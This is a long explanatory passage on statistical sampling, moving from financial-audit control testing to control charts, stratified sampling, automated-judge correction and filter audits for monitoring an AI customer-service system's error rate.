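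Auditors use much smaller samples for controls that operate infrequently. For a monthly control, the British firms checked two to four months out of twelve. If the control failed in three months of the year, an auditor who checks two months has a 55% chance of missing every failure, and one who checks four has a 25% chance. Checking so few months is close to the old habit of testing two months' entries, which Carter criticised in 1951, but auditors now have other evidence to consider alongside the result.

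When an auditor finds a failure, he can look for another control that would have caught the same error, or stop relying on the control and test more of the underlying transactions. Two of the six firms in the survey also let him double the sample and accept the control if he finds no more failures. An auditor who checks 25 cases has a 10% chance of accepting a control that fails 8.8% of the time, but if he may check another 25 after a single failure, the chance rises to about 12%. An expert at a third firm said it was more common there to change the other tests, because a larger sample would probably turn up more failures. Two of the British firms allowed a different approach, in which the auditor plans for one failure from the start and checks 40 cases instead of 25. This gives nearly the same protection as finding no failures in a sample of 25.

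One of the seven firms did not base its control samples on a statistical model. Some others struggled at first to explain how their methods followed from the statistics, often because the methods were decades old. Three relied heavily on colleagues in their global networks to answer the regulator's questions.

### Haphazard selection

In haphazard selection, an auditor picks items without a fixed method while trying to avoid conscious bias. The standards allow it, but not as part of a statistical sample. It made sense when ledgers were on paper and numbering every entry took hours. It has few advantages now that an auditor can usually export the ledger to a spreadsheet and have software pick the items. It is still used in stock counts, for example, where an auditor walks round a warehouse, picks boxes from the shelves and checks that they appear on the stock list.

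In several inspections, the FRC found that the sample calculator showed "Random" when the team had picked items haphazardly. The label matters because an auditor who believes his sample is random will project its errors across the whole balance, even if he passed over the invoices that were hard to find. In multiple cases, teams gave no reason for picking haphazardly when they could easily have drawn a random sample. After the review, all seven firms agreed to consider stating clearly in their guidance that random selection is better.

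Christensen and colleagues found that five of their six firms allowed haphazard selection when testing controls, but only one of them required a larger sample. For tests of balances, all six used it and three required a larger sample. The AICPA's guide suggests adding 10% to 50%, which would raise a sample of 79 items to between 87 and 119, but the extra items do not remove the bias in how they are selected.

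### Testing every item

Auditors increasingly use software to test a whole population, for example by matching every invoice to a shipping record and a payment. The firms in the FRC's review disagreed about how far this would replace sampling. One expected sampling to become a "last resort" for cases where neither controls nor data tools would work. Others said that some clients' data was too poor to analyse this way, and that people with the right skills were hard to recruit. Even the firms that favoured this approach expected to keep sampling controls.

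In the United States, the PCAOB adopted rules on such software in June 2024, and its guidance says they apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that the PCAOB acted because its inspectors had found auditors who did not properly evaluate the reliability of a company's data or follow up items that the software flagged. Under the rules, auditors must investigate flagged items and decide whether they point to misstatements or to weaknesses in the company's controls. An auditor who tests only selected items must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. The rules cover software analysis in general, not AI specifically.

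Some commenters on the draft asked whether an auditor could stop if the software tested every item and flagged none. The board declined to say because circumstances vary too much. It gave the example of an auditor who matches the quantities on a company's invoices with the quantities shipped. Both sets of records come from the company, and a match is weak evidence if an employee has forged both, so the auditor might also need to check a sample of customers' purchase orders and cash receipts.

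In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, proposed revisions to three of them, including the standard on audit evidence. Comments are due by 15 December, and the board's work plan sets a target of the end of 2027 for the final versions. The sampling standard, ISA 530, is not one of the three, though the package includes matching changes to other standards. The proposals would still affect how much auditors sample. According to the Australian standards board's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026), auditors would no longer have to test the figures in every material balance regardless of risk. Outside the higher-risk areas, they could rely on tests of controls alone if the controls reduced the risk far enough. For some balances, a sample of 25 approvals could then be the only sample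 they take. Auditors would also have to evaluate whether the information they use is reliable and get evidence for their answer, rather than only consider its reliability as they do now.

Regulators are only starting to deal with AI tools. In November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides on managing the quality of these tools, according to the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants' *International News*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reports that new leaders of the PCAOB dropped nearly all of the projects they inherited but kept the one on technology. The agenda on the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page lists planned guidance on companies' and auditors' use of what it calls "super intelligence", but no project on sampling.

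Software that tests everything still leaves auditors with a lot of work. If it checks 500,000 invoices against payments and flags 1% of them, investigating the 5,000 flagged invoices at 15 minutes each would take 1,250 hours. The PCAOB's rules let auditors group flagged items that share a cause. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved, and both the contracts and the accounts allow for that. If 3,500 of the flagged invoices fit this explanation, an auditor can read the contracts, have the software recalculate the amounts and clear most of them together. But the auditor has to establish that the explanation is true, because accepting the company's word for it could mean clearing real errors too.

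Suppose another 1,200 are part-payments that the company attributes to agreed discounts. If the auditor checks 59 of these at random and finds an agreement for each, he can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the group, or 60 invoices, lack one. Sampling by value would give him a limit in pounds instead. The remaining 300 have nothing in common, so he would have to look into them one at a time, which alone would take 75 hours.

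He also needs to consider the 495,000 invoices that the software did not flag. It compared amounts, so it would not detect a sale recorded in the wrong year or billed to the wrong customer. To find such errors, he can check a random sample of unflagged invoices against documents from outside the company. If he checks 299 and all are correct, up to 1% of the rest, or nearly 5,000, could still be wrong.

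## Tracking the error rate over time with control charts

The customer-service firm gets a new result every day and has to decide each time whether the system's error rate has changed, whereas an auditor judges a year that is already over. The firm's reviewers might find three wrong replies on Monday, seven on Tuesday and two on Wednesday even if the true error rate stayed at 2%.

A control chart plots such results in time order, with limits that show how far they usually vary by chance. Walter Shewhart, who sketched the first one in 1924, separated common causes of variation, which are always present in a process, from assignable causes, which are unusual disruptions that somebody can find and remove. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with an eleven-year-old, Patrick Nolan, who recorded his school bus's arrival time for about five weeks.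 The bus came at 8:19 on average, and the limits were about 8:10 and 8:27. It arrived after the upper limit twice, once because of a broken door opener and once because of a new driver. On the other mornings, traffic, passengers and weather each shifted the time a little, and no single cause was worth looking for.

### Why reacting to every bad day makes things worse

Someone who mistakes ordinary variation for a real change will adjust a process that doesn't need it. Deming called this tampering and demonstrated it with a marble and a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes the experiment, someone drops a marble through the funnel towards a target and tries various ways of moving the funnel to get closer. Suppose he moves it after each drop to make up for the last miss. If a marble lands 2 cm to the left by chance, he moves the funnel 2 cm to the right, and the next marble's miss is its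 own chance error plus the 2 cm he added. Every result then contains two chance errors instead of one, so the variance doubles and the marbles scatter about 41% more widely than if he had left the funnel alone.

In Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, engineering students fired a catapult at a target 80 inches away. Their distances varied most when they adjusted the catapult as they went, and much less once the team agreed on one way of launching and kept the catapult still. This was a classroom demonstration with one team, but the result agrees with the arithmetic of the funnel experiment.

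The firm's managers would probably tamper by rewriting the AI system's instructions. Even when the error rate is steady at 2%, reviewers find five or more wrong replies on more than one day in three. A manager who orders a rewrite after each of those days will change the system two or three times a week, and any rewrite can introduce a new fault. The manager will also tend to believe the rewrites work, because most bad days are followed by a better one even if nothing is changed.

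### Building the chart

The firm first needs a baseline. The textbook chapter recommends at least 25 samples, which for the firm means 25 days and 5,000 replies. If reviewers find 100 errors in them, the average error rate p is 2%. With n replies checked per day, the limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a sample of 200 replies and an average error rate of 2%, the standard error is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 200, or 0.99 percentage points. The upper limit is three standard errors above the average, or 4.97%, so ten errors in a day's sample trigger an alarm. Three standard errors below the average is less than zero, so the firm sets the lower limit to zero, which means no single day's result can count as an improvement.

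The same chapter describes a factory that made cardboard cans for frozen orange juice. Inspectors checked 50 cans every half hour until they had 30 samples, and the defect rate in two of the samples was above the upper limit. A temporary, inexperienced worker had been running the machine during one of those half hours, and the factory had started on a new batch of cardboard during the other. The engineers dropped both samples and recalculated the limits. The process now looked stable, but 21.5% of the cans were still defective. The staff could not lower that rate by investigating bad half hours, but adjusting the machine brought it down to about 11%.

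A control chart therefore doesn't show whether an error rate is acceptable. The firm could have a stable system that sends 200 wrong replies a day, and it would have to change the system to reduce them.

### How long detection takes

The average run length is the average number of samples up to and including the one that raises the alarm. If each sample independently has the same chance P of raising it, the average run length is 1/P. At the firm's usual error rate of 2%, P is about 0.75%, so the firm will have a false alarm about once every 134 days. Its earlier rule, to switch the system off whenever more than 3% of a sample was wrong, would have given one about every nine days.

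If the true rate doubles to 4%, a day's sample has a 28% chance of containing ten or more errors, so detection takes 3.6 days on average. In that time the firm sends about 1,400 wrong replies, 700 more than usual. About one time in five, the firm will still have no alarm after five days.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average days to an alarm | Extra wrong replies sent by then |
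|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 134 | none |
| 3% | 8% | 12 | 1,200 |
| 4% | 28% | 3.6 | 700 |
| 5% | 55% | 1.8 | 500 |
| 10% | over 99% | 1 | 800 |

A rise to 3% does the most damage, because the firm takes so long to notice it.

If reviewers check only 50 replies a day, the upper limit is about 8% and four errors trigger an alarm. The firm then takes about seven days to notice that the error rate has doubled, and 2,900 wrong replies go out in that time. It also has a false alarm every 56 days.

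The alarm level also depends on the baseline. If the 25 baseline days had happened to average 2.1% instead of 2%, the alarm would sound at 11 errors. False alarms would fall to about one in 400 days, but the firm would need five and a half days on average to notice a doubling of the error rate. Moving the limits always trades false alarms against speed of detection, and only a larger sample improves both.

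### Small shifts that last

An ordinary control chart uses only the latest sample. Factories have long added rules about runs, such as raising an alarm after seven results in a row above the average. Used alone, that rule would take about 32 days to detect a rise in the firm's error rate to 3%.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. Each day the firm takes yesterday's total, adds the number of errors, and subtracts a fixed allowance k. If the total falls below zero, the firm resets it to zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives a formula for the allowance. To notice a rise from an average of four errors to six,

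k = (6 − 4) / ln(6/4) ≈ 4.9

which rounds to 5. The firm sounds the alarm when the total reaches 10.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots an average that gives older results gradually less weight. The statistician S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959. With a weight of 0.2, each day's value is 0.2 times the new count plus 0.8 times the previous day's value. If the counts average four and the multiplier is the usual three, the upper limit is 4 + 3√(0.2 × 4/1.8), or 6.

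Suppose the error rate has gradually risen and reviewers find 6, 5, 9, 7 and 8 errors on five days. The ordinary chart gives no alarm because every count is below ten.

| Day | Errors in 200 | Cumulative sum (alarm at 10) | Weighted average (alarm above 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 6.2 |

The textbook compares this CUSUM with an ordinary chart that signals at 11 errors. When the error rate rises to 3%, the CUSUM takes 9.7 days on average to detect the change, and the ordinary chart takes 23.5. The CUSUM also has fewer false alarms (one in 422 days, compared with one in 352). The firm's own chart, which signals at 10 errors, would take 12 days and have three times as many false alarms as the CUSUM.

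When the error rate jumps to 5%, the ordinary chart detects it slightly faster than the CUSUM (2.4 days against 2.6), because the CUSUM's running total still includes the earlier good days. The textbook therefore suggests running both. An EWMA with a weight of 0.4 is a compromise between them. For measurements such as lengths or weights, it detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 13 samples, compared with 44 on an ordinary chart, when both give false alarms equally rarely. It detects a large shift nearly as quickly as the ordinary chart.

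### Rare errors

Suppose one reply in 1,000 reveals another customer's address. On four days out of five a sample of 200 contains no such reply, and a chart of daily rates is mostly a row of zeros. The firm can instead chart the gap between errors, meaning the number of replies its reviewers check from one such error to the next. At an error rate p, the chance that the next error comes within g replies is

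1 − (1 − p)^g

The average gap between errors is 1,000 replies, or five days of checking. The firm can detect a rise in the error rate sooner by adding several gaps together than by looking at each one alone. A single gap of five replies or fewer would be a reasonable alarm, since it has only a 0.5% chance at the old rate. But if the rate rises tenfold to 1%, only about one gap in 20 is that short, and the firm would wait some ten days to see one. Three gaps in a row that total 340 replies or fewer also have about a 0.5% chance at the old rate, but a 66% chance at the new one.

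*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found the same weakness in records of escalator breakdowns. A CUSUM chart that tracked both the time between faults and the repair time gave a clear alarm by the 16th event. A Shewhart chart of the same data never did, even with limits so tight that it would have given a false alarm every 50 events. It missed the change because no single gap was extreme.

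### Grouping the samples

Like a batch, a sample should come from items made under the same conditions, so that changes in those conditions show up as differences between samples. Textbooks call such a sample a rational subgroup. The can factory could trace its two bad samples because each covered one half hour, with one operator and one batch of cardboard. If inspectors had mixed a whole day's cans, they would have seen a slightly higher error rate for the day without knowing which half hour to investigate.

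Suppose the firm's AI supplier updates its model at noon and the error rate rises from 2% in the morning to 6% in the afternoon. The day's average is 4%, so a sample of 200 replies from the whole day has a 28% chance of raising the alarm. If the firm instead charts 100 replies from each half of the day separately, with an alarm at seven errors, the afternoon sample has a 39% chance of raising the alarm, and if it does, the manager knows that something happened around noon. False alarms increase only slightly, from one in 134 days to about one in 123.

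Very large samples can make the limits too narrow. With 5,000 replies checked a day, they would be only 0.6 points either side of the average, and the alarm might sound every Monday just because Monday's customers ask harder questions. The firm can then set its limits from the average difference between consecutive results, as in Patrick Nolan's chart, so that they reflect how much the rate actually varies from day to day.

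### What changes in an AI system

A machine that makes cans changes when someone adjusts it or its parts wear out. An AI system can change for more reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including updates to the model, new kinds of users, different questions and changes in the documents that the system looks up. For the firm, the likely ones are:

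- a new model version from the supplier
- an edit to the prompt, the written instructions the firm gives the model
- a new price list or returns policy
- customers from a new country, or a rush of questions after a product recall
- a new reviewer with stricter standards, who raises the measured rate while the true one stays the same

The firm will know about some of these changes in advance, but not all. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's accuracy changed between snapshots even though the version name stayed the same. The daily chart has to detect the unannounced changes.

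When the firm knows the system has changed, it should start a new chart and note the date and the change on the old one. The old limits apply only to the previous version, and averaging the two versions together would hide a difference between them. If both versions run for a while, each needs its own chart. Each large group of customers also needs its own chart if errors may be confined to one group.

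The firm should also check more replies for the first few days after a change. Checking 800 on the first day instead of 200 raises the chance of noticing a doubling of the error rate that day from 28% to about 80%, but takes 30 extra hours of reviewing. The firm can avoid the extra reviewing by letting the new version answer only 1,000 customers a day at first and checking 200 of those replies. Detection still takes 3.6 days because the sample is the same size, but the new version will have written about 140 wrong replies by then instead of 1,400. On the CUSUM, the firm can start the total at 5 instead of 0 after each change. With this head start, noticing a rise to 3% takes 6.1 days instead of 9.7, and false alarms increase only slightly.

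*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a paper on using AI models to label research data, recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known answers and rerunning the model on it whenever the supplier, version or settings change. If the results are clearly worse, the researchers pause or go back to the old version. The firm could do this with a few hundred old customer questions before a new version goes live. The fixed set can also help explain later changes in the error rate. If the daily samples get worse but results on the fixed questions don't, the cause is probably a change in the customers or the firm's records rather than in the model.

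Some systems drift all the time, so old limits soon stop fitting. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies Shewhart's charts to groups of AI programs that work together. It uses fixed limits where normal behaviour is stable and recalculates them from a moving window of recent results where it isn't. For the firm, a moving window could hide a steady rise in errors. If its error rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a week, limits based on the last 25 days would follow about a fifth of a point behind, and the rate could reach 3% in ten weeks with hardly more alarms than usual. A chart of an error rate should keep its fixed limits until someone has decided that a new level is acceptable.

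### Charts on working AI systems

Few accounts have been published so far. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from September 2026, mentions only a small number of reports of monitoring in everyday medical use.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 AI programs that together process scans more than 10,000 times a week. Staff chart how often each program runs, with limits based on previous years. Two programs that averaged about 30 runs a week dropped to zero. One stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the description of a type of scan. The other stopped because the hospital's technical architecture had changed. A third chart, of how often radiologists responded to a program's results, jumped because a new user was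 clicking on results they didn't need.

These charts track use, not errors, and Mayo relies on staff to report wrong results. They also work only for programs that run often. By the standard formula for counts, the lower limit for a program that averages four runs a week is 4 − 3√4 = −2, so a week with no runs would not trigger an alarm. The firm could still copy the idea at almost no cost, and without reviewers, by charting how many replies its log records from each channel. It would then notice at once if the log stopped recording a channel.

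Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a public tracker that measures the success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, through daily tests on selected tasks from a coding benchmark. The tracker's makers started it after Anthropic described in September 2025 how the quality of its models had slipped. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, forum user qwesr123 reported that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month.

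A drop that small takes weeks to establish. If a tracker ran 50 tasks a day and the tool solved half of them, a single day's score would typically be off by seven percentage points, and a month's by 1.3. Testing for a significant drop every day also gives too many false alarms unless the test allows for repeated looks, which is the problem McPherson described to doctors. Because the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code, a lower score could come from the tool or from the model inside it. To separate them, someone would have to run the same tasks on an older release as well.

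## Sampling the outputs of AI systems

The inspectors in the orange-juice factory could sort every can into good or defective, but a customer reply can give the right refund and the wrong deadline. The firm has to decide whether one mistake makes the whole reply wrong. If replies average five factual claims and 2% of replies contain one false claim, the error rate is 2% per reply but 0.4% per claim. A manager who wants to know how many customers received false information needs the rate per reply. An engineer comparing two versions of the system, one of which writes longer replies, may prefer the rate per claim.

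Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate university-level mathematical statements into Lean, a computer language that lets software check proofs. Lean can reject a badly formed translation, but it can't check whether a well-formed one means the same as the original, so people had to judge that. Reviewers graded each translation from 0 to 10 and counted 9 or 10 as faithful. Three reviewers graded the same 59 translations, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of them. They differed more on 67 translations that AI judges had rejected. One reviewer considered 22 faithful, another 18, and the third, who graded only 62, considered 8 faithful. The translation of a statement about sets of matrices got grades of 10, 5 and 2. It left out the condition that every matrix has an inverse, without which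 the statement is false. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations.

The firm's reviewers will make mistakes like these too. The firm can have two people mark each sampled reply separately and a third settle disagreements, but this requires at least 400 checks instead of 200.

An AI system can state how confident it is in each reply, and a second AI model, called an automated judge, can mark each reply as right or wrong. Both usually cost much less than a three-minute human check, so the firm can use them on all 10,000 replies. Neither is reliable enough to use without human checks. The simplest method is to have people check a random sample of 200 replies. When 2% of replies are wrong, the resulting estimate is typically off by about one percentage point. Confidence scores and judges are worth adding only if they make the estimate more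 accurate with the same 200 checks.

### Grouping replies by the model's confidence

AI models often overstate their confidence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. On MMMU-Pro, a test whose questions include images, Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10 points above its accuracy, and another model's was 60 points above. A firm that trusted such figures would badly underestimate its error rate.

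The firm can still use the model's confidence scores to sort replies into groups. Suppose the model is very confident about 9,000 of the day's replies and less confident about the other 1,000. These two groups become the strata of a stratified sample. People check a random sample from each group, and the firm weights the error rates they find by group size. The confidence scores don't enter this calculation, so a score of 99.9% for the large group doesn't bias the estimate even if 1% of those replies are wrong. If both groups turn out to have the same error rate, the estimate is still about as precise as one from a simple random sample of the same size, provided the firm divided its checks in proportion to group size.

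How the firm divides its checks greatly affects the error in its accuracy estimate. Choi and colleagues tested this on answers that GPT-5.5 gave to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard text questions with known answers, of which it got 80.54% right. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and simulated a review 5,000 times, each time estimating the accuracy from 200 randomly chosen answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they split the 200 checks equally across the bands, and 2.46 when they split them in proportion to the size of each band.

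A plain random sample of 200 labels would be off by about 2.8 points, so the proportional split was as good as a plain sample of about 250 labels, and the equal split only as good as one of about 75. The equal split did badly because the model put most of its answers in the same few bands. If one of five bands holds 90% of the answers, an equal split uses only 40 of the 200 labels on that band, which largely determines the result, and 160 on the other 10% of answers.

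When errors are rare, the firm can do better than a proportional split. The most precise division gives each group a number of checks proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the group's size and p its error rate. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. If 1% of the firm's 9,000 confident replies are wrong and 11% of the 1,000 doubtful ones, the total is 90 + 110, or 200 wrong replies. A proportional split of 180 and 20 checks has a typical error of 0.97 points, which is hardly better than a plain sample. Neyman allocation gives 148 and 52 checks and brings the error down to 0.85, as a plain sample of about 270 would. The reviewers also find about seven wrong replies to correct instead of four.

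The firm doesn't know the two error rates in advance, so it has to estimate them. Choi and colleagues describe a method in which people first check about ten outputs from each group and use the results to divide the remaining checks. Pooling both rounds would then give an estimate that is too low on average. If a group's first ten outputs are clean by chance, the group gets few further checks and the lucky result dominates its estimate. If they contain several errors by chance, the group gets many more checks, which dilute the unlucky result. The firm can avoid this bias by counting the errors in the first-round outputs directly and using only the second round to estimate the error rate among the rest.

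A reviewer who read only the doubtful replies would have a targeted sample and would learn nothing about the 90 errors among the confident ones. If the reviewer checked 200 of the 10,000 replies without selecting randomly from both groups, and found 196 right, this would prove only that between 196 and 9,996 of the 10,000 are right.

### Correcting an automated judge

A judge can mark all 10,000 replies, but it will accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. Let A be the true accuracy, s the share of right replies that the judge accepts, and a its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong replies that it accepts. Its overall acceptance rate q is made up of right replies that it accepts and wrong ones that it lets through:

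q = sA + a(1 − A)

Subtracting a from both sides gives q − a = A(s − a), and so

A = (q − a) / (s − a)

In words, true accuracy = (acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate) / (acceptance rate on right answers − false-acceptance rate).

Suppose the judge accepts 98% of right replies and 40% of wrong ones. On a normal day, 9,800 of 10,000 replies are right. The judge accepts 9,604 of these and 80 of the 200 wrong ones, or 9,684 in total. The measured accuracy is therefore 96.8%, while the true accuracy is 98%. The formula gives the true accuracy, since (0.9684 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.98.

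The uncorrected figure would also mislead a manager who only wanted to track changes in the error rate. If the true error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the judge's figure would rise only from 3.2% to 4.3%, because it moves by 0.58 points (the gap between the judge's two acceptance rates) for every point of real change.

Only human reviewers can supply the two rates in the formula. If they check 200 random replies, about 196 will be right, and the judge will have rejected about four of those. That count typically varies by two, so the firm can estimate the judge's acceptance rate on right replies only to within about one percentage point. The formula divides this error by 0.58, which raises it to 1.7 points in the corrected accuracy. The firm also has to estimate the false-acceptance rate from about four wrong replies, which brings the total error to about 1.9 points. That is almost twice the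 error of ignoring the judge and counting the wrong replies in the sample.

Choi and colleagues compared how many human labels each method needs for the same precision. They had eight models mark each other's answers, which made 56 pairs on each test. Using a judge saved human labels in 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. A judge can agree with the answer key most of the time and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when it marked GPT-5.5's answers, but about 80% of those answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 80% of the time. Using Sonnet 5 as the judge took about four times as many human labels as a random sample. The best pair, GPT-5.5 marking the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 30% fewer than a random sample.

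The judge also costs money to run. The researchers calculated the price of a human label above which each of the six pairs would save money, and it ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At the firm's $1.50 per check, four of the six would save money.

Even this count favours the judges. It assumes that researchers can choose how many right and wrong answers to label, but somebody has to find the wrong ones first. At a 2% error rate, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 replies to find 100 wrong ones. The tests were also multiple-choice, so they had an answer key and the grades were not in dispute. The judge's two rates must also stay the same between the labelled replies and the ones it marks later, and a new kind of error could change them suddenly.

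A different judge could still help the firm. When errors are rare, it matters most that the judge seldom rejects right replies, because nearly all replies are right. By Choi and colleagues' formula, a judge that rejected 0.5% of right replies and accepted 10% of wrong ones would need about a third as many labels as a plain sample, not counting the search for wrong replies. The judge in the example needs more than three times as many.

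The same correction works for people, if the firm has measured how often its reviewers pass wrong replies and reject right ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula does badly partly because it uses the 200 human checks only to study the judge, although they also show directly how many replies are wrong. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses them for both. Count a reply as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated error rate is then

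(judge's rejection rate on all replies) + (average of human mark − judge's mark in the sample)

The judge rejects 3.16% of the day's replies. Suppose that in the sample of 200 it rejected four replies that people found right, and accepted two that people found wrong. The average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's is (2 − 4)/200, or −1 percentage point, so the estimated share of wrong replies is 2.16%. The method doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's error rates on right and wrong replies. It works with any judge as long as people check a random sample of the same replies that the judge marks, though a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

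This one does. The judge disagrees with people on 2.76% of replies, which is more than the 2% that are wrong, and the estimate is typically off by 1.17 points. Later versions of the method therefore give the judge a weight w:

(human error rate in the sample) + w × (judge's rejection rate on all replies − judge's rejection rate in the sample)

If the sample contains an unusually large share of rejected replies, it probably also contains too many wrong ones, so the second term lowers the estimate. Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and w = 0 gives a plain random sample. The best weight is the difference between the error rates of rejected and accepted replies. The judge rejects 316 replies, of which 120 (38%) are wrong, and accepts 9,684, of which 80 (0.8%) are wrong. The best weight is therefore about 0.37, which reduces the typical error to 0.88 points.

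The firm doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from the same 200 checks, which include only about six rejected replies. Choi and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Eyre and Madras and by Mani and colleagues, which found that estimating the weight from few labels can add a lot of uncertainty. Also in 2025, Boyeau and colleagues used the method to evaluate AI models with automatically generated labels, and Park and colleagues adjusted how much it relied on the judge according to how useful the judge proved.

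The firm can avoid the problem by checking more rejected replies. It splits the replies into two strata by the judge's verdict, as it did with confidence. If reviewers check 170 accepted and 30 rejected replies, the typical error is 0.73 points. The table compares these methods, each with 200 human checks.

| Method | Typical error (points) | Plain random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|
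| Correction formula, with rates from the sample | 1.9 | 55 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 1.17 | 140 |
| Plain random sample | 0.99 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.88 | 255 |
| Groups by confidence, 148 and 52 checks | 0.85 | 270 |
| Groups by judge's verdict, 170 and 30 checks | 0.73 | 370 |

The last three rows show the best each method could do if the firm knew the error rates beforehand. In practice, the firm would use last month's figures to decide how to divide its checks, and would lose a little precision. The same judge can make the estimate much worse or noticeably better, depending on how the firm uses the judge.

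### What a judge's rejections are worth

Zhang and colleagues had people check both accepted and rejected translations. A translation was accepted only if it was well formed in Lean and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The human reviewers confirmed 111 of 116 accepted translations as faithful, but also found that 16 of 74 rejected translations were faithful. They read all 67 rejections from one translation system and found 13 faithful. The other three were among seven rejections from a second system, which was tested on 60 randomly chosen statements.

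These audits give a better estimate of how many translations are faithful than the judges' verdicts alone. The first system translated 227 statements, and the judges accepted 131 of the results, or 58%. An expert had confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations, which suggests that about 125 of the 131 are faithful. Adding the 13 faithful translations that the judges rejected gives about 138, or 61%. The judges' two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, but finding this required checking both the accepted and the rejected translations.

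As systems improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are real errors. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, f the share of right outputs that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

When the judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors if 30% of outputs are incorrect, but only 8% are if 1% of outputs are incorrect. In the second case, there are so many correct outputs that the judge's mistaken rejections outnumber the real errors.

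Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2, judging alone, rejected 54 of their well-formed translations, and a follow-up review attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. Two AI models did this review, including Claude Opus 5.5, which was therefore judging its own translations. On translations that people had already graded, the review missed about one error in six. But nine cases don't depend on any reviewer, because GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved to be equivalent.

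Reviewers who read the 316 replies that the judge rejects each day will find that 196 of them are fine, and after a few weeks they may start to pass replies without reading them properly. They will still find far more errors per reply than if they read random replies, of which only one in fifty is wrong. But if the system improved until only 0.5% of its replies were wrong, only 30 of about 230 rejections would be real errors, with nearly seven false alarms for each one.

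### Checking what a filter discards

Reviewers read only the rejected translations from the newer models. GPT-5.2 accepted nearly 380 others, and nobody knows how many errors those contain because no human checked them. The same problem arises wherever people see only what a filter flags. If the firm's reviewers read only the 316 rejected replies, they correct 120 errors and miss the 80 among the accepted replies.

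Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reviewing flagged items, however thoroughly, cannot show how many items a filter missed. Whatever labels the flagged items receive, the filter could have missed nothing or could have been wrong about every item it discarded. A reviewer who sees only flagged items cannot tell these cases apart, so the only safe upper bound on the misses is the total number of discarded items.

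When an AI filter decides which items people review, people also have to check a random sample of the items it excludes. Suppose a filter passes 30,000 of 100,000 items to reviewers and excludes the other 70,000. If people check a random 1,000 of the excluded items and find none that should have been passed on, the upper bound on the miss rate among excluded items at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. The filter may therefore still have missed up to about 210 of the 70,000 items.

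The bound rises quickly with each miss found in the sample. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, people check 300 of the 70,000 items at a slightly stricter confidence level of 97.5%. If they find no misses, the filter may have missed up to 853 items. If they find one, the bound rises to 1,287, and if they find two, it rises to 1,668.

They also prove that no audit can do much better. To rule out m or more missed items in a pool of N, people have to check a number of items roughly proportional to N/m, even if they use earlier results to choose each item. For a pool of 70,000, ruling out 100 or more misses takes about 2,100 checks that find no misses. Ruling out ten or more takes about 18,000, a quarter of the pool, so the filter saves much less work than it seemed to.

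Whether 210 possible misses are acceptable depends on how many relevant items the filter found. If the 30,000 flagged items include 6,000 relevant ones, 210 misses would be about 3% of all relevant items. If they include only 300, the filter may have missed about two-fifths. The share of relevant items that a filter finds is called its recall, and estimating it requires sampling both the flagged and the discarded items.

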